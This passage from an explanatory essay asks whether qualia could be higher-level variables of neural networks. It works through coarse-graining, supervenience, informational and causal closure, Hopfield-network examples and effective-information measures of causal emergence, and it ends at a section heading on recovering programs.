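# Higher-level descriptions of neural networks, and whether qualia are variables in such a description

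## What it would mean for a quale to be a higher-level variable

When a person looks at a ripe tomato, billions of neurons are active. In principle, a neuroscientist could describe that activity completely by listing the state of every neuron at every moment. The list would be far too long to understand, and much of it would have nothing to do with the tomato. A shorter, more useful description might consist of a modest number of quantities, each computed from many neurons. One of them might represent the colour of the object in view and have the value "red". Red also looks a certain way to the person, and philosophers call this felt quality of an experience a quale (plural qualia). Is the quale one of these quantities, a value of one, or something else that merely accompanies it?

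The question applies to neural networks in general. A neural network is a large collection of simple units that influence one another. In a brain, the units are neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses and affect other neurons through junctions (synapses) of varying strength. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind language models and image classifiers, the units are numbers. The program computes each number by multiplying other numbers by weights, adding the results, and applying a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights.

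### Microstates, macro variables and temperature

Most of the vocabulary for levels of description comes from physics, and a gas is the easiest place to learn it. A litre of helium at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² atoms. Its microstate is its complete state at the lowest level under consideration, here the level of whole atoms. To write the microstate down, a physicist would need three numbers for the position of each atom and three for its velocity, some 1.5 × 10²³ numbers in all. To say whether the gas will warm or cool a thermometer, the physicist needs one number, the temperature T. In a gas like helium the average energy of motion of the atoms fixes it:

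average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT

where m is the mass of an atom, v its speed and k a constant of nature (Boltzmann's constant). A rule of this sort, which gives the same value to many different microstates, is a coarse-graining. The quantity that comes out is a macro variable.

Coarse-graining discards detail. If every atom reversed its direction, or if two atoms exchanged velocities, the microstate would change but the temperature would not. *When the map is better than the territory*, a 2016 paper on causation at different scales, turns this into a condition on grouping. If two small elements make up one large element, swapping their states should leave the large element unchanged. Carroll and Parola (2024) point out in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that words like "temperature" and "wetness" don't apply to single particles, though they are indispensable for describing what particles make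 up.

*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) treats coarse-graining as lossy compression, like shrinking a photograph file by dropping detail. The practical questions are then whether a finite set of macro variables describes the phenomenon to within a stated tolerance and, if so, which coarse-graining distorts it least.

Neither question has a guaranteed answer, because nearly all coarse-grainings are useless. The average height of every thousandth helium atom is a macro variable by the definition above, but a useless one. Carroll and Parola stress that throwing away information about a system normally ruins prediction. A macro variable is useful when it has a law of its own. They test for this by comparing two ways of getting from the present microstate to a future macro value. The first computes the macro variable now and applies the macro law. The second applies the microscopic law and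 computes the macro variable at the end. If both give the same value, at least approximately, the higher-level description works. A bottle of warm gas in a cold room passes this test, because an engineer can calculate how fast it cools from the two temperatures and the properties of the bottle, without tracking individual atoms. A macro variable has a closely related property, informational closure, when its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does.

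The temperature of the gas cannot change unless something about the atoms changes, so philosophers say that temperature supervenes on the microstate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the relation with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same surface shapes and colours, since those supervene on the molecules, but it need not have the same price, since price depends on who painted it. Supervenience need not hold in both directions, since the atoms in a sealed bottle move constantly while the temperature stays the same.

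The "cannot" is stronger in some cases than in others, and this will matter for consciousness. No possible copy of the painting could match it molecule for molecule and differ in its arrangement of colours. The Wiedemann–Franz law ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity, so two metals cannot differ in one without differing in the other. But the encyclopedia assumes that the law itself might have been different, so this "cannot" has only the strength of a law of nature.

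Multiple realisability is the possibility that one higher-level state arises from many different lower-level arrangements. Helium and neon, for example, can have the same temperature although their atoms differ. Philosophers usually use mental examples. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of memory, which relies on the hippocampus in humans and on the mushroom bodies, a quite different structure, in bees. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used such cases in 1967 to argue against the view that a mental state is the same thing as one kind of brain state. Philosophers disagree about how common these cases are. The entry also describes an experiment in which researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. Sceptics answer that these ferrets saw much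 worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of visual cortex. It is therefore unclear whether the same ability had a truly different basis.

The last two terms, weak and strong emergence, describe how a higher level relates to a lower one. Emergence is weak when the higher level follows in principle from the lower, however long the derivation, and strong when it does not follow and needs laws of its own. Temperature is weakly emergent. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defines strong emergence in the same way but calls a fact weakly emergent when the low-level principles would not lead anyone to expect it. He holds that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Carroll and Parola find this hard to reconcile with physics. Quantum field theory makes definite predictions about the electrons in a brain, and they argue that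 strongly emergent consciousness would require some of those predictions to be false. Chalmers's paper offers a way to avoid this conflict, because it distinguishes new qualities from new behaviour. A new quality might appear by law whenever the brain is in a certain state and have no effect on any electron. But the quality would then have no influence on what the person does, which presumably includes what they say about it.

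### Programs, machine code and Marr's three levels

The second example, computers, is the source of the analogy at issue. Programmers write source code, text in a language that people can read, such as the line c = a + b. A processor cannot execute this text, so a program called a compiler usually translates it into machine code, the elementary instructions of a particular processor: copy one number from memory, copy another, add them, store the result in memory. The names a, b and c need not survive the translation, since the processor works with locations in memory (a later experiment on recovering programs depends on this loss).

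Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use the same line of code in *Software in the natural world* to explain what software is. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors or most other facts about the hardware. They propose that a system runs software when it has a macroscopic level closed off in this way from the details below, and they ask whether it could be useful to think of the brain as running software over neurons. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out.

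In this analogy, neural activity is to the mind as machine code is to a program. A full recording of every neuron would be like a printout of the machine code, complete but almost unreadable. The variables a psychologist wants, such as what colour the person sees or how much a burn hurts, would be like the variables in the source code. One difference is that somebody wrote the program's source code, so a reconstruction can be checked against it, whereas nobody wrote one for the brain, and the brain may not have a unique one. Machine code is itself a higher-level description of voltages in transistors, just as the firing of a neuron is a higher-level description of ions crossing a membrane, so which level counts as the bottom depends on where the investigator starts.

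The neuroscientist David Marr drew the distinction more carefully in his book *Vision* (1982). He held that understanding a system that processes information requires answering questions at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps it follows to get from one to the other. The implementation level concerns what physical parts carry out those steps. For example, if a machine multiplies numbers, multiplication is the computation. The machine might use repeated addition or long multiplication, which are different algorithms, and it might run either one on silicon chips or brass gears.

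A proposal that the experience of red is a variable has to say which of these levels the variable belongs to. If it belongs to the computational level, anything that discriminates colours as a human does has it, whatever goes on inside. If it belongs to the algorithmic level, two systems that do this could still differ in it. Michael Tye makes a similar point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* (last revised in 2025). Two computers that always give the same product for the same pair of numbers match at a coarse level but may be running different programs. Likewise, two people might apply the word "red" to all the same things but differ in their finer internal organisation. Computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness whatever the material, therefore comes in versions that differ in how much detail "the right computation"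 includes.

### What the word "qualia" covers

Tye's entry distinguishes four uses of the word "qualia". In the broadest, qualia are the qualities a person notices when attending to what an experience is like, and it is difficult to deny that they exist. The other three uses add theoretical claims. Some philosophers have meant properties of sense-data, the inner picture-like objects that earlier theories of perception placed between the mind and the world. Many now mean properties of experience that are intrinsic and represent nothing. A body's mass is intrinsic, for example, but its weight is not, because weight depends on the body's relations to other things. The most demanding use adds that qualia are non-physical and impossible to describe, and that the person who has them cannot be mistaken about them.

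Only the broad use of "quale" leaves open whether qualia are higher-level variables. If a quale is non-physical by definition, it can't be a quantity computed from neurons. Even requiring qualia to be intrinsic causes trouble, because a variable in a program is defined largely by its relations, meaning what sets it and what it affects.

Some philosophers deny that qualia exist as usually described. Daniel Dennett argued in 1988 that the traditional notion is incoherent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on qualia explains why using the example of beer, which many people dislike at first and later enjoy. If a drinker cannot tell whether the taste has changed or only their reaction to it, then people do not have the sure knowledge of their qualia traditionally attributed to them. If liking the beer changes how it tastes, then the taste depends on attitudes and reactions and is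 not intrinsic. Illusionists go further. On the strong form of their view, experiences only seem to have felt qualities, and Dennett later likened qualia to Santa Claus. Tye finds the strong form hard to take seriously, but he notes that some illusionist writing fits a milder reading, on which qualia are unreal only in the theory-laden senses and still exist in the broad sense.

### Four claims that sound alike

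Suppose researchers have found a macro variable, V, in the visual system that takes one value when a person sees red and another when the person sees green. V might be related to the experience of red in at least four different ways, and writers on the subject often shift from one to another without saying so.

The weakest relation between a variable V and an experience is correlation, meaning that when V has the value "red", the person tends to be having the experience of red. We can test this directly by recording brain activity alongside people's reports. The most informative cases are those where the experience changes while the light at the eye stays the same, because otherwise V might only be tracking the light. Even if the correlation were perfect, V might be tracking something else that accompanies the experience, such as the decision to report it.

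A stronger claim is that the experience supervenes on V, meaning that the experience cannot differ unless V differs. This is also much stronger than the familiar claim that experience supervenes on the brain. For comparison, the pressure of helium and the speed of sound in it both supervene on the atoms. To a good approximation, the speed of sound also supervenes on the temperature alone, so two bottles of helium at the same temperature carry sound equally fast. Their pressures can still differ, because pressure also depends on how densely the atoms are packed. We could test the claim about experience with interventions that change the neurons a great deal while holding V fixed. A single case in which the experience changed would refute the claim. Cases in which it stayed the same would support the claim, but however many there were, they could show at most that a law of nature prevents the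 experience from differing. Whether it is impossible in a stronger sense is a question for philosophical argument. Chalmers accepts that in the actual world the state of a person's brain determines what they experience, but he takes this connection to rest on additional basic laws, which could have been different.

The identity claim is that the quale and V, or the quale and V's having the value "red", are one thing under two names. Covariation alone cannot establish this. In helium, temperature and the speed of sound rise and fall together, and each determines the other, but only one of them is a speed. The support for an identity comes mainly from what it would explain. For example, the identity of water with H₂O explains why nothing can be one without being the other. Likewise, if the quale is V, no further law is needed to connect them. It would also support the identity if the distances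 between V's values matched how similar the colours look to people, and a mismatch would count heavily against it. Any property that the quale has and V lacks would also count against the identity, because a thing cannot differ from itself. Much of the philosophical literature consists of attempts to find such a property, and both sides often use the comparison with heat and molecular motion.

On the replacement view, there are no qualia for V to be identical with, and a mature science would replace talk of qualia with talk of V and similar variables. Besides finding V, defenders of this view need an account of introspection, the process by which people form beliefs about their own minds, that explains why people would be convinced that they have qualia even if they had none. Arguments like the one about beer also support replacement if they show that the ordinary notion of qualia contradicts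 itself. Recordings will rarely decide between replacement and identity, since supporters of either could accept the same measurements of V. They disagree about whether V is enough like what people meant by "the way red looks" to be called a quale. That depends partly on how many of the traditional features of qualia, such as being intrinsic or beyond description, something must have to count as one.

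## The mathematics of when a higher level has laws of its own

To state informational closure exactly, we need a measure of how well one quantity predicts another. The usual choice is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For example, a truthful report of how a fair coin landed carries 1 bit about the coin, while a random guess carries none.

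### Informational closure

Let X be the microstate of a system and Z a macro variable computed from it. Rosas and colleagues call Z informationally closed when

I(past of Z ; future of Z) = I(past of X ; future of Z)

Here I stands for mutual information, the past includes the present moment, and the equality must hold for predictions of Z at every future time. The left side measures how well Z's own history predicts Z, and the right side measures how well the complete microscopic history of X predicts it. The right side is never smaller, because the history of X determines the history of Z. When the two sides are equal, the extra detail in X doesn't improve predictions of Z, though it may be very useful for predicting other things.

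The Ehrenfest model, a toy model of diffusion, meets this condition exactly. Suppose 40 molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. Let Z be the number of molecules on the left, currently 30. Z falls by one with probability q × 30/40 and rises by one with probability q × 10/40, regardless of which 30 molecules are on the left. Knowing which ones they are would therefore not improve a prediction of Z, though it would help predict where a particular molecule will be next.

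The equation includes the past of Z as well as its present value because predicting some closed variables requires their earlier values. For example, if a system cycles through four microstates, a, b, c, d, in that order, and Z is A in the first two and B in the last two, then Z runs A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B. The last two values of Z always determine the next one, though the latest value alone does not. Knowing the microstate would not improve the prediction, so Z is closed.

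*Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (Biehl, Salge and Polani, 2014) traces informational closure to work by Bertschinger and colleagues in 2006 on when one can describe a system without referring to its environment. The paper also extends the idea in a way that is useful for perception. It considers a sensor that writes its measurement into a memory. In the weaker of the paper's two conditions, the sensor's present state must predict the memory's next state as well as the complete microstate does. A variable V that tracks the colour in view is in the same position as the memory. V changes whenever the light at the eye changes, so its own past cannot predict it, and V on its own will fail the equation if X includes the light. It is reasonable to require instead that V be closed together with some other macro variables, including ones that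 describe what reaches the eye.

### Causal closure

What predicts Z can differ from what causes it, so Rosas and colleagues also ask which facts about the microstate make a difference to Z. They group together all microscopic histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future of Z. Each group is called a causal state. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form an abstract machine, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which retains every microscopic distinction relevant to Z and no others. They then group histories of Z alone in the same way to get Z's ε-machine (epsilon-machine), the best predictor of Z that can be built from macroscopic information alone.

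Z is causally closed when the states of these two machines match one to one. In the Ehrenfest model with 40 molecules, both machines have 41 states, one for each possible count. Any two microscopic states that lead to different predictions about future counts therefore already differ in their current count.

Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure, even though it seems more demanding because it requires the same structure and not just the same amount of information. The υ-machine is the coarsest grouping of microscopic histories that loses no information about Z's future. If Z's own history also loses none, the grouping it produces must be at least as fine as the υ-machine's. But Z's ε-machine is the coarsest grouping of Z's histories that loses no information about Z's future, so it cannot be finer than the υ-machine.

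How much the word "causal" means here depends on what X includes. Rosas and colleagues say that their causal states support conclusions about interventions only if X describes the system completely, or if the probabilities in X would stay the same under intervention. Otherwise the states are causal only in Granger's sense, in which one thing causes another if it helps to predict it. This matters for recordings from brains, which miss most of the neurons. A variable might look closed simply because the recording left out the detail that would have improved the prediction. Biehl and colleagues are more cautious still. When one macro variable predicts another in their models, they call this "apparent" control, because the underlying process still drives everything. (Whether that leaves macro variables with any causal work to do is the subject of the causal exclusion argument, which a later section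 covers.)

### Lumpability and computational closure

Both conditions are awkward to check because they refer to whole histories. Markov chains, systems whose next state depends only on the present one, have an easier test. A table of the probabilities of moving between states, called transition probabilities, describes such a chain completely. Merging states usually breaks the Markov property, because the next merged state then depends on more than the present one. A chain is strongly lumpable for a given merger if, for every choice of starting probabilities, the merged chain is still Markov and has the same transition probabilities.

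For the merged variable to be closed, all microstates within a lump must have the same total probability of moving to each lump. In a system with three states a, b and c, merging a with b works if a and b lead to c equally often. If each leads to c 10% of the time, an observer who cannot tell a from b can predict moves to c just as well as one who can, even if a usually stays put while b usually moves to a. If a leads to c 10% of the time and b 40% of the time, knowing which of them the system is in would improve the forecast, so the merged variable is not closed.

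The ε-machine for the microscopic process X retains whatever is needed to predict X. Z is computationally closed when merging states of this machine gives the ε-machine for Z. A scientist with the microscopic theory could then reach the macroscopic one just by simplifying it. Most macro variables are not computationally closed. Rosas and colleagues give a three-state chain whose microscopic machine has only two states, while the machine for one of its coarse-grainings has infinitely many. The coarse-grained variable does not show which state the system is in, so the best prediction depends on how long the variable has kept its present value.

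They prove that a causally closed variable is also computationally closed, provided it is computed from the present microstate and not from earlier ones. The converse is false. In one of their counterexamples, a chain has four states. It moves from states 1 and 3 to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The variable Z is A in states 1 and 2, and B in states 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, Z behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, so its past doesn't help predict it. Its best predictor therefore has a single state, which can be obtained by merging all the states of the chain, so Z is computationally closed. But the current microstate determines the next value of Z. The left side of the closure equation for one step ahead is therefore 0 bits and the right side is 1 bit, so Z is not causally closed.

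This chain is weakly lumpable, meaning that the merged chain is Markov for at least one set of starting probabilities. If the chain starts in state 1 with certainty, Z is no longer a fair coin. The last of the main theorems links weak lumpability of the causal states to computational closure and, under some technical conditions, strong lumpability to informational and causal closure. Informational and causal closure are therefore more robust, since they do not depend on the system being in its usual statistical state. The link is also useful in practice, because existing algorithms for finding lumpable mergers can be run on the causal states.

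### A memory network worked through

The Hopfield network is a simple model of how a brain could store memories in its synapses. Each of its n neurons is either on (+1) or off (−1). To store a set of patterns, the modeller sets the weight between neurons i and j to

w(i, j) = (1/n) × the sum over stored patterns of pᵢpⱼ

where pᵢ is the state of neuron i in the pattern. Two neurons that agree in most patterns thus excite each other, and two that usually differ inhibit each other. At each step, every neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a total h and switches on with probability (1 + tanh βh)/2. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1, and β sets how reliably neurons follow their input.

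Rosas and colleagues show that such a network has a closed macroscopic level. The proof is short enough to follow in a network of four neurons that stores one pattern, (+, +, −, −). Let xᵢ be the present state of neuron i, and define the overlap m as

m = (1/4) × (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄)

The overlap is 1 when the network is exactly in the stored pattern, −1 when every neuron is in the opposite state, and 0 when half of them match. With one pattern, the weight between neurons i and j is just pᵢpⱼ/4. The input to neuron j is therefore

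hⱼ = (1/4) × pⱼ × (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄) = pⱼm

The individual states have dropped out, and only m remains. The probability that neuron j will match the pattern at the next step is (1 + tanh βm)/2, the same for every neuron. With β = 1, the sixteen microstates fall into five groups:

| Overlap m | Number of microstates | Probability that each neuron matches next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.881 |
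| 0.5 | 4 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 0.269 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.119 |

Given m, the neurons update independently, so the probabilities for the next overlap can be calculated directly. From m = 0.5, all four neurons match at the next step with probability 0.286, exactly three with 0.420, two with 0.232, one with 0.057 and none with 0.005. These probabilities are the same for each of the four microstates with m = 0.5, so knowing which one the network is in would not improve the forecast of the next overlap.

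The state of neuron 1 is also a macro variable by the definition used here, since it maps eight microstates to + and eight to −, but it is not closed. In the microstate (+, +, −, −), m is 1 and neuron 1 will be + next with probability 0.881. In (+, −, +, +), neuron 1 is again +, but m is −0.5 and the probability is 0.269. The neuron's earlier states improve the prediction slightly because they carry some information about m, but they do not determine it. So a variable of the whole population can have a simple law even though no single neuron has one.

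When the network stores several patterns, each pattern has its own overlap, and the input to a neuron is the sum of the overlaps, each multiplied by the neuron's state in the corresponding pattern. The probabilities for the next microstate still depend on the current microstate only through the overlaps. In this sense, the network retrieves a memory at the level of overlaps.

The calculation includes a connection from each neuron to itself, which many versions of the model leave out. Without it, the input to neuron j in the small network is pⱼm − xⱼ/4. At m = 0.5, each of the three neurons that match the pattern has a probability of 0.622 of matching it at the next step, and the one that doesn't match has a probability of 0.818. The overlap is still closed, because m determines how many neurons match and how many don't. With three or more patterns, the overlaps generally don't determine the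 number of neurons of each kind, so closure is only approximate. The error is small when the network has many more neurons than patterns.

### Why closed levels resemble software, and where the resemblance ends

Rosas and colleagues describe causally closed levels as software-like because an outsider can control them while ignoring lower-level details. A programmer can control c in the line c = a + b by setting only a and b. Similarly, in the Ehrenfest model, setting the count and leaving everything else to chance gives as much control over later counts as placing every molecule by hand. It is also far easier, and they suggest that this may be why organisms, which can manipulate only large-scale quantities, can affect their surroundings at all.

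A closed level also reduces the computation needed for exact simulation. Some researchers model refugee movements with many individual agents who travel between locations. Under certain conditions, the number of people at each location is closed, so a program can track the populations without representing any individual. The computation required then depends mainly on the number of locations and hardly at all on the number of people.

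Being software-like in these respects is a weaker condition than being software in the everyday sense. The paper argues that causal closure is necessary for a process to be software-like, then adopts the explicit working assumption that it is also sufficient, in order to explore the consequences. The definition doesn't require symbols, instructions or a program that could be copied to another machine, and even the count of molecules in two chambers meets it.

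Closed levels fit well with multiple realisability, since two quite different microscopic systems can have macro variables that obey the same law. Substrate independence, which is often confused with multiple realisability in discussions of minds, is the stronger idea that the material doesn't matter. According to the paper, the closed-level approach does not, at least in principle, support this stronger idea. The causal relations among the microscopic parts determine which macroscopic processes can run on them, so some processes may be possible only on certain kinds of substrate. In the Hopfield network, for example, the overlap obeys a simple law because the weights have a particular form, and with arbitrary weights the law would fail. If a quale turned out to be a closed macro variable in the brain, it would still be an open question whether a computer could have the same variable. Computational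 functionalists would have to show that the computer's parts support the same law, and that the law is all that matters.

### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

It would help to know in advance where closed levels are likely to occur. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proposes that they come from symmetries in the dynamics. A symmetry here is a way of rearranging microstates that leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged. If g is the rearrangement, x a microstate and x′ a possible next one, then

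probability of moving from g(x) to g(x′) = probability of moving from x to x′

In the Ehrenfest model, exchanging the labels of two molecules is a symmetry, because the same rules apply to every molecule. We can group two microstates together whenever a symmetry turns one into the other. For the gas, this groups together all arrangements with the same count. Rosas proves that in a Markov process the resulting variable is always closed. If a symmetry g turns microstate x into g(x), every route from x has an equally likely counterpart from g(x), and both end in the same group. The chances of reaching each group are therefore the same from x and g(x).

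A system with several symmetries has several closed levels, since each smaller set of symmetries that is complete in itself (a subgroup) gives a finer level. In the four-neuron network, exchanging neurons 1 and 2, or neurons 3 and 4, leaves the dynamics unchanged, and these exchanges sort the sixteen microstates into nine groups. Exchanging neurons 1 and 3 while reversing the sign of both is also a symmetry, and adding it merges the nine groups into five, one for each value of the overlap m. Adding the reversal of all four neurons merges m with −m and leaves three groups. Rosas's paper treats the overlaps as the groups that exchanges of neurons produce, but in this network exchanges without sign reversal produce only the nine groups.

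For a larger test, Rosas built Hopfield networks with 400 neurons arranged in a 20 by 20 square. The networks stored the letters G, J and R, each in all eight orientations produced by quarter turns and reflections. This makes the rotations and reflections of the square symmetries of the weights. Ignoring all of these symmetries leaves a variable that represents which letter the network is retrieving, whatever its orientation. Ignoring only the rotations leaves the letter and whether it is mirrored. Rosas measured how well the value of variables like these predicted their value 250 steps later. The variables based on symmetry did substantially better than randomly chosen coarse-grainings with the same number of values.

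This is a sensible check on the theory, but random coarse-grainings are easy to beat, because nearly all coarse-grainings predict badly. The comparison also does not directly test closure, which requires that the full state of the 400 neurons predict no better than the symmetrical variables. The support for closure comes from the proof. The simulation shows that the symmetrical variables also carry useful information in practice.

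Symmetry of this kind is sufficient for closure but not necessary. In the three-state example, a and b can be merged as long as they lead to c equally often. They may differ in every other respect, in which case exchanging them is not a symmetry. Rosas has a more general theorem that covers such cases by averaging the transition probabilities over each group, but it is harder to use as a guide because checking the averaged condition is much the same as checking closure itself. Exact symmetries also seem unlikely in a brain, where neurons differ in their connections, so the symmetry theorem may be useful there mainly for suggesting variables that are approximately closed.

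### What closure lets through

Some closed variables are of no interest. Suppose part of a system is pure noise, with each value independent of everything that came before. Neither the microstate nor the noise's own past helps predict its next value, so both sides of the closure equation are zero. A quantity that never changes is also closed, because there is nothing left to predict. Closure is therefore not enough to make a variable a quale, or even worth studying.

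Rosas and colleagues deal with these cases by comparing ε-machines. Noise and constants both have machines with only one state, so they perform no computation. Two exact copies of the same process in a system count as separate closed levels but have equivalent machines. Listing machines instead of variables removes much of this clutter.

Some variables that never change still pass the test. The paper compares two cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to a fixed rule. In one, each cell adds its own value to those of its two neighbours and becomes 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The parity of the number of 1s in the row (whether it is odd or even) then never changes. If the row starts at random, the parity preserves 1 bit about the starting state indefinitely, which is a simple form of memory. In the other automaton, each cell adds its own value to that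 of only one neighbour. The number of 1s is then even after every update, whatever the starting state, so its parity preserves nothing about that state.

A more serious problem for the identity claim is that interesting systems usually have many closed levels. They form a lattice, in which some levels are coarser versions of others and some pairs are not comparable. In one of the paper's examples, a walker moves at random over a network of tightly connected communities. The community the walker is in is a closed variable, and so is the size of that community, which does not distinguish between communities of equal size. In the four-neuron network, the microstate with its sixteen values is trivially closed, and the coarser levels with nine, five, three and one values are also closed. Anyone who proposes that qualia are closed macro variables must say which closed level they belong to, and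 the mathematics so far does not determine which.

Finding the closed levels is also difficult. A system with five microstates has 52 possible coarse-grainings, but one with sixteen, like the small Hopfield network, has about 10.5 billion. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is not straightforward to apply to data from large systems, mainly because the ε-machines may be too large to estimate. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have over a million joint states, and a recording would have to contain each relevant history many times. The theory also assumes that the system's statistics do not change over time, but a brain's statistics change as it learns.

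Even with a good recording, a test of whether a variable is closed can be wrong in either direction when data are finite. Simple estimates of mutual information tend to count chance coincidences as real dependence when there are many possible states, which makes a closed variable look as though it isn't closed. A variable that isn't closed can also look closed, because the prediction model is too weak to use the information in the microstate.

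### Effective information and causal emergence

Closure does not rank the levels that satisfy it. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a ranking in 2013, based on how strongly the states at each level determine what happens next. To calculate it, put the system into each of its n possible states with equal probability, let it take one step, and find the mutual information between the state chosen and the state that follows. This is the effective information (EI). When a higher level has more of it than the level below, they speak of causal emergence. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, breaks it down as

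EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single possible successor, and 0 when every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 0 when the effects are spread evenly over all states, and 1 when every state leads to the same one. The factor log₂ n is the number of bits needed to specify one state out of n.

In a chain with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3, and state 4 always leads to itself. If all four states are equally likely at first, they are equally likely one step later, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state and no degeneracy. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty if it is state 1, 2 or 3 and none if it is state 4, an average of 1.189 bits. The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

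Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A, and calling the other state B, gives a closed description, since A always leads to A and B to B. With A and B equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the present state removes all of it, so the effective information rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. Hoel explains such gains by multiple realisability. Individual microstates have unpredictable successors, but the possible successors belong to the same higher-level state. He compares this to the way a code can protect a message from noise.

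However, merging the states was not the only change. At the lower level each state had a weight of 1/4, so the three states in A had a combined weight of 3/4. The higher-level calculation gave A a weight of 1/2. If A keeps the 3/4 it had, and B keeps 1/4, the uncertainty about the next state is

(3/4) × log₂(4/3) + (1/4) × log₂ 4 = 0.811 bits

Knowing the present state removes all of this uncertainty, so the effective information is 0.811 bits, the same as before the merger.

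In every system, any gain in effective information depends on changing the weights. If the higher level keeps the weights of the lower one, its present and next states are simplified versions of the lower-level states, and simplifying two quantities can never increase the mutual information between them. In chains that split into separate, uniformly mixing groups, the gain measures only how unequal the groups are in size. For example, with two groups of four states, the effective information is 1 bit at both levels, although the higher level is as orderly as in the four-state chain.

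Hoel acknowledges that critics, including Frederick Eberhardt, Lin Lin Lee and Scott Aaronson, have objected to using a uniform distribution. He replies that each level needs its own set of possible interventions. An experimenter who wants to know how strongly a light switch controls a bulb compares the switch's two positions, and would not weight them by the number of atoms involved. This is a reasonable description of experimental practice, but it means that the extra 0.189 bits in the four-state chain come from the experimenter's decision to treat A and B as equally likely. Someone who knew only the chain's transition probabilities, and had no reason to prefer any set of weights, could not say whether causal emergence had occurred.

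The 2025 version makes two main changes. It drops the factor log₂ n and compares levels by determinism minus degeneracy alone, or by an alternative score, sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Sufficiency is the probability that a cause brings about its effect. Necessity is high when the effect would be unlikely without that cause. The old and new scores for the four-state chain come out as follows:

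| Score | Four states | Two states, equal weights | Two states, original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective information (bits) | 0.811 | 1 | 0.811 |
| Determinism minus degeneracy | 0.406 | 1 | 0.811 |
| Sufficiency plus necessity minus 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |

As Hoel claims, the new scores rise at the higher level even when the weights are unchanged. Determinism minus degeneracy rises only because of how it is normalized. It equals the mutual information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. With the original weights, the mutual information is 0.811 bits at both levels, but the divisor falls from 2 for four states to 1 for two, so the score doubles. Sufficiency rises because state 1 leads to any particular successor only a third of the time but always leads to some member of A. This is a real regularity, though part of the increase comes from specifying the effect less precisely,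 which always makes it easier to bring about.

The other change is that the theory no longer selects a single level. The original version picked the level with the most effective information and excluded the rest, even the microscopic level. The new version measures how much each level adds to the score along a path from the microscopic level through successively coarser ones. In one of Hoel's examples with eight states, the score starts at 0.66 and rises to 1 by the time four equivalent states have been merged, after which further merging adds nothing. He also defines emergent complexity, which is high when many levels contribute. The result depends on the path, and the theory does not yet have a way to combine different paths. For a theory of qualia, the change avoids the odd conclusion that neurons have no causal role, but it also removes the rule that would have selected one level at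 which to look for qualia.

Hoel distinguishes closure from causal emergence. He argues that closure shows that a higher-level description is valid, but not that it contributes anything causally. Before calculating any scores, he discards coarse-grainings that misdescribe the dynamics, which he identifies by starting the system in every possible state and checking whether both levels give the same predictions over five steps.

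Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, similarly give closure and effective information different roles, using category theory, a general mathematics of structures and the mappings between them. In their framework, a claim of emergence must specify an admissible coarse-graining and a property that improves under it. Closure bears on whether the coarse-graining is admissible, and effective information is one of many properties that could improve. Liu and Zhang report no new calculation favouring either approach, and they state that the verdict on a given system can depend on which property is chosen.

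Their paper makes clear why neither test can replace the other. Liu and Zhang point out that the original theory chose the level with the highest effective information without checking how accurate its law was. Suppose that in a three-state chain, a leads to a or b with equal probability, b leads to a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and c stays put. Merging a with b raises the effective information from 0.737 to 0.758 bits, even when the states at each level are weighted equally. Yet the merged state has no law of its own, because the system can leave it in one step from b but not from a. Conversely, merging all the states of any system into one satisfies closure perfectly but gives no information about what the system will do.

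Exact closure is probably too strict a requirement for brains. Liu and Zhang define a closure defect, which is the largest gap, over all the states considered, between the two predictions in Carroll and Parola's test. A researcher would have to decide how large a gap to tolerate. Liu and Zhang recommend setting constraints like this, and choosing the property to be compared, before searching for a favourable coarse-graining, because a search over enough candidates will usually find one that fits the data by chance.

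## Recovering a known program from chips and artificial networks

A large system has too many possible coarse-grainings to check them all, so researchers need methods that pick out promising variables. They can test those methods on systems whose higher-level description is already known. The simplest example is a computer running a compiled program.

### What a compiler keeps and discards

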